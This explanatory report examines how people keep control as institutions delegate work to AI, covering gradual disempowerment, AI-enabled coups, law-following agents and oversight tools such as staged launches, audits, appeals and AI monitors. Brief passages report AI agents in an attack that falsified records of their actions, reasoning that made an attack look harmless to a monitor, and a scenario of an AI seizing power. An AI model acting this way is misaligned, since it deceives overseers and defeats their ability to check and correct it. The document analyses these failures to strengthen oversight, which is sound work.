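Several nuclear powers have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

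The two international statements are political commitments, with no inspections to show whether anyone is keeping them. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, joined neither.

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the 2022 pledge also covers the information behind that decision. The broader wording is safer because the information can be wrong. The false alarm of 1983 began in a warning system, and the officer on duty could doubt it partly because he had other evidence. A president with ten minutes to decide, and only an AI system's assessment of what is happening, would satisfy the 2024 statement. But she would be in much the same position as the referees in Nevada's plan, who have five minutes to sign a ruling that software has prepared.

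## Could people lose control of institutions without any single disaster?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any single disaster. They hand work to AI one task at a time, usually for good reasons, until they can no longer influence what their institutions do. There would be no moment when the failure became obvious, as there was at Knight Capital, where staff knew within an hour that something had gone badly wrong.

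*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. More automation alone would not meet that standard. Disempowered people could still be numerous and prosperous, and they could keep their formal authority.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and companies broadly serve people both because people control them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. A state needs workers to pay taxes, clerks to run its offices, soldiers to follow orders, and a public that mostly complies. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

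If AI supplies the work, institutions depend less on people. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $70 billion comes from taxes on wages. If an unpopular policy leads people to work 10% less, the government loses $7 billion. If AI has taken most jobs and wage taxes bring in only $10 billion, the same protest costs the government $1 billion, so it has less reason to change the policy.

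Competition pushes institutions to take people out of decisions. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and the winner can use its profits to lobby for rules that suit it.

Oil states partly show what could happen, since they need little tax from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue.

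### A tax agency, step by step

Here is how the argument could play out in a tax agency.

1. The agency uses AI to choose which tax returns to audit. Auditors still do the audits, and revenue rises.
2. Companies use AI to find gaps in the tax code and invent schemes faster than auditors can read them. To keep up, the agency lets its own AI agents assess companies' tax without approval.
3. Auditors retire and the agency doesn't replace them. The remaining staff get out of practice, and few can tell whether an assessment is right without asking the system.
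4. Ministers want to change a tax, but only the system can estimate how much each option would raise. They choose from the options it has worked out, and parliament passes rules too long for its members to read.
5. AI replaces much of the workforce, and most revenue now comes from a few companies that own AI systems. The finance ministry pays close attention when those companies complain, and less when voters do.
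6. A taxpayer can still appeal. Her AI adviser argues with the agency's, and the judge relies on a summary from a third system.

People can lose control of an institution without anyone breaking a rule or any system malfunctioning. A tax agency has no competitors, but it still has to keep up with the companies it taxes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process. Once an institution treats human deliberation as a cost, it has a reason to delegate more. Its people then lose the capacity to contest decisions, so the delegation becomes permanent.

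The first three steps resemble things that agencies already do or plan. Step 5 is much more speculative, and the argument depends on it. As long as most taxable income comes from people's work, ministers have a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content, even if they employ few auditors.

### Would the people in charge let it happen?

Past automation did not cause people to lose control of institutions. Machines took over much of the work on farms and in factories, yet voting rights spread during the same period. Kulveit and colleagues respond that displaced workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, whereas AI may eventually compete for nearly all work, including any new jobs. If they are right, past automation gives little reassurance about AI. But their argument is much weaker if people keep a large share of valuable work, as they did after earlier automation.

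In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. He accepts that most people might, but asks how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems did what they wanted. These leaders would be few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. He guesses that extreme concentration of power in a few people is ten times more likely than all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI.

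David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out in an interview that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. These examples show that people can keep their formal power while losing real influence. In both cases, though, power passed to other people, which is closer to what Davidson predicts. An ordinary taxpayer loses her influence either way, so the difference matters little to her.

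Davidson also thinks that people could live on income from capital after wages disappear, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. But the state might not be willing to share the money, and it would also have to find the income. Fagan warns that AI systems with no traceable owner could escape tax and undercut workers and businesses that pay it, although he thinks governments could offer bounties to anyone who takes control of such systems.

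More fundamentally, Davidson objects to treating delegation as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more capable and shares their aims. A taxpayer might well prefer the automated agency if it is fair and quick. But she would want a way to replace it if it stopped being fair, and by step 6 she may not have one.

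Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the strikes, protests and new political movements that could stop or reverse them. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

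Resistance seems likely, but these examples show its limits. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and workers would lose that kind of leverage if AI could do their work. Resistance therefore has the best chance of succeeding early, while institutions still need people.

Voters and courts would also keep their formal powers, but people can lose the benefit of those powers even when AI isn't involved. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 25 countries have experienced democratic backsliding, the gradual erosion of democracy by elected governments, since 1990. Only four have recovered their original quality of democracy, and three of those recoveries are too recent to count as sustained. Some of the other declines are also recent, so more countries may recover.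 Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that voters will undo a gradual loss once they notice it.

### When nobody can refuse an order

Officials can also protect the public by refusing to do what they are asked. In September 1972 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, so Walters locked it in his safe.

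An automated tax agency might have no official like Johnnie Walters, the IRS commissioner who refused to audit the people on Nixon's enemies list. Its AI agents could open the audits as soon as someone with the right access entered the names. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI could make possible "perfect enforcement", in which even the smallest breaches of the law are found and punished, and could give great power to whoever controls the agents. Nearly everyone has made some mistake on a tax return, so a president who could choose whom to audit could punish most opponents for real errors.

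An unlawful order is much more likely to be carried out quietly if it needs fewer people. Suppose each person involved has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking the order, independently of the others. The chance that everyone quietly complies is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰) if the order needs 200 people, but about 90% if it needs only five people to run the software.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to the seizure of a whole state. Someone who wants to take power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace them. They are concerned about three routes:

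- A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government and the army later use.
- A small group could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

In an AI-enabled coup, the system obeys the person controlling it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developers did not want. Training AI to be more obedient would help prevent such attacks but would make a coup easier.

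The two dangers can also occur together. According to a comment in the discussion of the coup report, a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. If the system had aims of its own, it would have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself.

### Human officials often obey

Human officials sometimes comply when they should object, and any comparison with obedient software should allow for that. Robodebt continued for years although many officials had reason to doubt that it was legal. The calculation above may also overstate the protection people provide, because it assumes that they decide independently. If all 200 people look to the same superior for a lead, the chance that they all comply could be much closer to the chance that one person does.

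Bureaucracies deliberately discourage officials from refusing orders. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order exactly as if he agreed with it. This ideal makes sense because an official who can refuse to harass the president's opponents can also refuse to give a minority the benefits parliament has voted for them.

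Human refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard, but it can still deter leaders. A president who isn't sure whether the tax chief will obey or leak the list to a newspaper may decide not to ask. Software that is certain to carry out the order removes that doubt.

### Who would decide what an AI system must refuse?

Developers could build AI agents to refuse illegal actions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that agents should do this even when the actions would serve the person they work for. Such agents might refuse more reliably than many officials, because they have no career or pension to lose.

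An AI agent could refuse to audit a list of political opponents if nobody gives a tax reason, but other orders are harder to judge. A president could order audits of every charity in a field where most charities oppose him, which might be persecution or a response to real fraud. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often disagree about which orders a subordinate should refuse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to AI, and that some actions are harmless until software does them at enormous speed and scale.

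Someone has to decide what the law requires in doubtful cases. If the government's own lawyers decide, the safeguard may fail when the government is the one acting unlawfully. In Robodebt, the Cabinet proposal falsely claimed that no new law was needed, and a law-following agent that accepted this would have gone ahead. If the developer decides, a private company can overrule an elected government. A court has the best claim to decide, but courts are slow, so the agent would have to wait for a ruling before doing anything it could not undo.

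A 2026 dispute showed how hard this is in practice. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave. According to a University of Oxford commentary, it bars Claude from helping anyone seize illegitimate control of society. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks, like a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense.

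The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then gave the company a designation ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has. But these limits depended on the company's refusal, and a government can look for another supplier that will allow those uses.

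A leader who wants to replace thousands of reluctant officials has to dismiss them and find others, and some of those dismissed will talk to journalists. Replacing an AI model that refuses orders may take one software update. Refusal built into AI is therefore a much stronger protection if the person giving the orders cannot change the model alone.

### Can an institution take the work back?

A gradual loss of control would be much less worrying if people could easily take back decisions they had delegated. Some institutions have done so. Michigan stopped letting its computer make fraud findings, Australia ended Robodebt, and Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a pilot. In each case, the institution either still had staff who could do the work or didn't need it done.

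Lost staff are probably the hardest obstacle. Suppose the tax agency has cut its auditors from 10,000 to 1,000. It can train 1,000 recruits a year, and a tenth of its auditors leave each year. It would need more than 14 years to get back to 8,000 auditors, and the government that began the rebuilding would probably have lost office by then. A larger training budget would shorten this, but the agency would be hiring people for jobs its software already appeared to do well.

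The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* makes a related complaint about the American government. A president can replace a troublesome official, but nobody can remove the software that does most of an agency's work until something else can do it.

Contracts add to the problem. If a supplier owns the model and stores the records in its own format, the agency may have to pay to get its past decisions in a usable form. Before it signs, while it still has other bidders, the agency can avoid much of this by insisting on access to its records and a handover period.

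The law can also make an automated system hard to remove. If parliament sees the software assess tax returns in a day, it may shorten the legal deadline from six months to a week. The agency would then miss the deadline, and so break the law, if it went back to human assessors. The finance ministry will also have spent the savings, and it may reward managers for automating more, as the UAE does with its ministers.

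Jedlička compares such *lock-in* to the width of railway tracks, which was expensive to change once companies had built lines and trains to fit it. American railways eventually replaced more than 20 incompatible widths with one standard, so lock-in can be overcome. But the railways all gained from being able to exchange trains, whereas a tax agency that gives up its software while companies keep theirs may only fall behind them.

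Competition is fiercest between armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that commanders may think it irresponsible to keep human operators if AI is faster and cheaper. It suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Both sides could then keep officers who can refuse orders, with neither losing an advantage, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

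### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking its role in lawmaking and security forces. A large share would be weak evidence of lost control by itself, because people might still control the systems. The signs below are better evidence.

| What to watch | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
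|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Wages provide less revenue, and governments respond less to voters | Wages provide less revenue, but governments respond to voters as before |
| Elections | New ministers cannot change what automated agencies do | New ministers change it quickly |
| Court rulings | Agencies keep unlawful systems because they cannot work without them | Agencies switch the systems off and cope |
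| Abuse of power | Leaders use AI for orders that staff had refused | Systems refuse such orders, and the public finds out |
| Expertise | Ministers cannot check the system's advice without another AI system | Independent staff can still check it |

So far, little evidence supports the later stages of the argument. People still do most paid work, and the reversals in Michigan, Australia and Amsterdam count against the argument. But each reversal involved a single system in a place where courts, journalists and officials still worked largely without AI, so these cases don't show what would happen if many institutions had automated at once.

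Davidson thinks much work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have better AI to help them. Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Waiting is reasonable for problems people can still fix later, such as how to tax AI income while voters have influence. It is much riskier when an agency is about to dismiss its last experienced auditors, or an army is about to replace soldiers who could refuse an order.

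## What oversight is possible when nobody approves each decision?

An agency that no longer approves individual decisions can still choose whether to use the software, limit what it may do, check samples of its work, and correct mistakes. Utah tried most of these in 2026, when it let AI systems prescribe medicine.

Since January, people in the state have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In October another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Doctors approve every prescription at the start of each pilot and are due to check only a sample by the end.

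### Deciding whether to use the software

Green, who found little evidence behind laws that require human review, proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would need evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that any planned human checks work. The agency would publish this explanation and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

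Public approval is the only check covered here that lets people reject the software's task altogether. Some welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and an audit of the fraud model's error rate could not have settled that objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly complains that American state officials often plan how to use AI without asking whether they should.

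Utah consulted experts but did not seek public approval. Several medical professionals reviewed Doctronic's plan before launch, and the state adopted many of their suggestions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which only advises that agency, complained that it learned of the agreement afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused. Under Green's proposal, board members could have objected before any patient used the system.

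Public approval can also lead to bad decisions. Flint gave up an effective tool for finding defective pipes under pressure from residents. And an agency often can't get good evidence about a system until it has tried the system on real cases. It could ask for approval twice, once for a small pilot and again for wider use, when everyone can see the pilot's results.

Later changes to the software may need approval too. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes a system after launch with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Caputo's proposal on updates would help where a new version in effect changes the rule the system applies.

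### Launching in stages

The terms of the two Utah pilots come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed although it is titled a draft, and from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic's condition for moving on comes instead from the Utah Department of Commerce's April reply to the medical board.

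| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Condition for moving on | "Consistent safety", with no stated pass mark | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval |

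*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Nolla's pilot lasts a year, covers only mild to moderate acne and refers harder cases to a doctor.

A serious fault that shows up in the first two stages affects at most 1,250 of Doctronic's patients, and fewer of Nolla's. Staging also keeps people reviewing the software's decisions while its error rate is unknown, when their review is most valuable. Because the patients are real, the state has less reason to worry that the AI is behaving well only because it has detected a test.

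Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Review does become episodic, which is acceptable only if the early stages have shown that the remaining errors are rare or mild. Whether they can show this depends on how much can be inferred from a stage in which reviewers find no problems.

Suppose a system seriously harms a share *p* of its patients. The chance that *n* randomly chosen patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so a clean run rules out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The limit is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of *p* the limit is

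*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Patients with no serious harm | Rate of harm still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's second stage, at most) | 0.6% |
| 1,000 (Doctronic's second stage) | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To rule out serious harm to 1 patient in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm, 60 times as many as Nolla's second stage can provide. The rule also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that any harm shows up in time, but Nolla's first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks.

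What the state counts also matters. Doctronic's agreement refers to the first 250 patients, whereas Nonalgorithmic describes the review as covering the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Counting by group is safer, because 250 error-free renewals of allergy tablets are poor evidence that renewals of blood thinners will be safe.

Nolla's 95% target has similar problems. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 2% to 11%. Doctors can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. In Doctronic's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, but they were judging from the information it had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, a doctor reading its notes would probably miss the symptom too. A better test would have some doctors question the patient themselves before seeing the AI's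 recommendation.

Doctronic uses its own doctors in the early stages, so outside review is important. The company claims 97% agreement and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its data for the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators.

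### Permissions and escalation

When software acts alone, the simplest protection is a short list of what it may do. Doctronic's AI may renew only the medicines on its list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start or change a treatment, and it can't renew controlled drugs. The time limit restricts how long a mistake can last, and patients must see a clinician after a certain number of renewals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list after safety concerns.

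The software can send doubtful cases to a person, which is called *escalation*. Doctronic's AI must escalate when a case is complex, information conflicts, or the patient may have complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Escalation puts scarce staff where they are most useful if the software can tell which cases are doubtful.

TechTarget's percentages show how well this worked in the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, they give roughly these numbers:

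| | Doctor thought renewal was fine | Doctor thought the case needed more attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the case | 87 | 193 |

The AI therefore escalated about three-quarters of the cases that doctors thought needed more attention. Doctors caught the other 65 because they were still checking everything. If the AI acted alone, most of those would go straight to the pharmacy. Many might do no harm, since the doctor often just wanted a new laboratory result. But some medicines on the list are safe only with regular blood tests, and public documents don't show that the system has access to the results. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

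The state's AI office welcomes the 87 overcautious escalations for now but hopes to reduce them in the long term without compromising safety. That may be difficult, because a system that escalates less readily will probably miss more cases that should be escalated.

A later count suggests that people still do much of the work. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That share is much smaller than the 72% it recommended for renewal earlier, so the two sources probably count requests differently.

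Small technical choices can also change how many cases reach a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight slightly different set-ups, and each was right 68% to 70% of the time. But when the same rule flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the set-up.

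At those rates, an office with 100,000 claims would send either 900 or 41,000 cases to people. Part of the difference arose because some set-ups could take the score before the model had reached its final answer. An office that buys a finished product might never learn this. It should check how many wrong decisions fall on each side of the threshold, and again after every update.

### Rate limits and a working stop

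A limit on speed or spending is cruder than escalation, but it doesn't rely on the software's judgement. Suppose a housing office decides 400 claims each working day and normally refuses 40. It could let the software issue at most 60 refusals a day and hold any further refusals for a person. A fault that refused everybody would hit this limit on the first morning, and the office would know something was wrong. Knight Capital had a limit too, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading.

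A slower fault could stay below the limit indefinitely. If the software wrongly refused five extra people a day, the total would rise only to about 45, and the office would harm 1,250 people in a year of 250 working days.

Somebody also needs the power to switch the system off. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that before launching a system, agencies should name the officials who hold that power. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must be able to recognise when to intervene and have the control to do it.

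In Utah, the AI office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but the medical board, which has the clinical expertise, could only ask the state to act. The state had a fair reason to refuse the board's request in April, since doctors were still approving every renewal. The same disagreement would be much more serious once the AI was working alone. The two bodies could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a pause, such as two serious injuries linked to one medicine.

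An agency will hesitate to shut off an automated system if it has no other way to do the work. Utah's patients can go back to their doctors, but a benefits office needs either staff who still regularly decide cases themselves or a rule that existing payments continue.

### What random audits can find

In a *sampling audit*, reviewers check randomly chosen past decisions to estimate how often the system errs. A small sample is enough to find common errors. Michigan eventually reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone, so reviewers who checked ten random files against proper wage records would almost certainly have found the problem.

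Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a fault harms 50 of an office's 100,000 claimants, and the office audits 1% of its decisions. Each harmed claimant has a 99% chance of not being in the sample, so the chance that it includes at least one of them is

*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%*

If the auditors would recognise the mistake only 60% of the time, their chance of catching it falls to about 26%. Even if they caught it, they would have one bad file among 1,000, which could look like an isolated error.

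Reviewing a larger share of cases helps a lot. A 10% sample, like Nolla's, has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of 50 harmed patients. But if the caseload is small, even a 10% sample contains very few cases. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 70 renewals a month up to September, so a 10% sample would contain about seven. If doctors reviewed about 80 renewals this way over a year and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%.

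An office can learn more from the same effort by focusing its checks on the decisions that do the most harm when they are wrong. If a tenth of its decisions are refusals, a random sample of 1,000 files will include about 100 of them. If auditors find no errors in those, the error rate for refusals could still be as high as 3%. If they instead check 900 refusals and 100 payments and find no wrong refusals, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. They would learn less about wrong payments, but most of those do less harm.

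A sample of past decisions can't reveal a fault that hasn't happened yet, so finding no errors in a good year's files is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. Audits are therefore much better suited to frequent errors than to rare, severe ones.

Finding rare weaknesses before they do damage requires testing a system with strange or hostile cases. Outside testers did this with Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. Such tests are worthwhile, but they cover only the problems that testers think of.

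### What it means when nobody appeals

Appeals can catch mistakes that auditors miss, because the people affected often know something that isn't in the file. The woman whose redundancy pay the software counted as her normal wage knows that it wasn't. But she has to read the letter, realise the decision is wrong and believe an appeal is worth the trouble. People who do all this are unlikely to be typical of everyone the office has wronged. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond.

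The fact that nobody appeals automated decisions does not show that they are correct. Michigan's 2017 review covered fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the state reversed most of those that the computer had made alone.

Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 of 100,000 claimants, and 50 of those 1,000 appeal and win. The office may conclude that it is wrong 0.05% of the time, when the real figure is 1%. A sudden rise in successful appeals is a warning, but a low number doesn't show that few refusals are wrong. The office could learn much more by reopening a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

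Appeals also catch wrong refusals far better than wrong approvals. If the system renews a prescription that a doctor would have refused, the patient has got what she asked for and has no reason to complain. If she later falls ill, she may blame her condition rather than the prescription. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. That is only mildly reassuring, because doctors were still approving every renewal and patients might not have recognised a mistake.

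Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must also report complaints every month, which makes it easier to notice a pattern.

When an appeal succeeds, the agency should look for everyone else with the same problem. In Australia, a tribunal repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the government kept using it against other people. Finding similar cases requires good records. Doctronic has to log every decision point, but its agreement frees the AI from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and make it available to her, which could make it harder for her to find out what went wrong.

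She may also struggle to get compensation. Utah can include restitution for users and civil fines in agreements of this kind, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Doctronic's agreement preserves patients' ordinary legal remedies, and the company has malpractice insurance. But Nonalgorithmic reports that the company's terms of service cap damages and require each patient to go to arbitration individually. If one bad update harmed 50 patients, each would have to prove the same fault separately. Even for Robodebt's victims, who could bring a class action, compensation was slow.

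### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An AI monitor can read every case. Under Doctronic's agreement, a language model would review all patient interactions, while doctors would eventually see only 5–10% of renewals. Full coverage should make rare faults easier to catch. If a monitor catches half of all harmful decisions and its misses are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one of 50.

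But the misses may not be independent. If all 50 decisions come from one fault, the monitor may detect that fault either every time or never. If it can detect half of all faults, it has a 50% chance of detecting this one, not much better than the 39.5% from the office's 1% sample.

On 191 of about 1,200 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups of the same model chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. When all eight agreed, they differed from the human coders about 21% of the time. The human coders may sometimes have been wrong, but a second opinion from the same model is still weak confirmation. Buying the monitor from another company may not help, since models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. A monitor is more useful if it has different evidence, such as the original payslip instead of the first system's summary.

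False alarms also limit how useful a monitor is. Suppose a monitor checks a million decisions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 50 of the harmful ones but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then have about 10,000 alarms to check, of which only about one in 200 is real, and they could easily start dismissing them.

Monitoring becomes harder still if the system's account of its work is misleading. An Anthropic monitor that read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning made the attack look harmless. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their actions, so monitors should use logs that agents can't edit.

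A monitor that works on today's model may work less well on its replacement. An agency should therefore retest the monitor whenever the supplier changes the model, by planting harmful decisions and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Which check catches which harm

| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public justification and approval | Wrong aims and unsuitable uses | Faults nobody foresaw, and later changes |
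| Staged launch | Frequent errors, before they reach many people | Rare or slow harms, and faults that arrive with an update |
| Narrow permissions | Any action outside the permitted job, whatever the cause | Harm done within the job |
| Escalation | Cases the software recognises as doubtful | Confident mistakes, and problems the data don't show |
| Rate limits and a stop | Sudden, large faults | Slow faults, and a single act that nobody can undo |
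| Random audits | Frequent errors, including bias if the sample is large enough | Rare faults, and disasters that haven't happened yet |
| Appeals | Wrong refusals that people notice and can afford to fight | Wrong approvals, and people who stay silent |
| AI monitors | Recognisable problems anywhere in a large caseload | Blind spots it shares with the system, and harm that misleading records conceal |

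An agency can cover many of the gaps by combining checks that don't all depend on the same record. If the housing office's software keeps only the woman's total income for the month, an auditor, an appeals officer and an AI monitor could all confirm the refusal. Keeping the payslip too would cost almost nothing and give each of them a chance to notice the redundancy pay.
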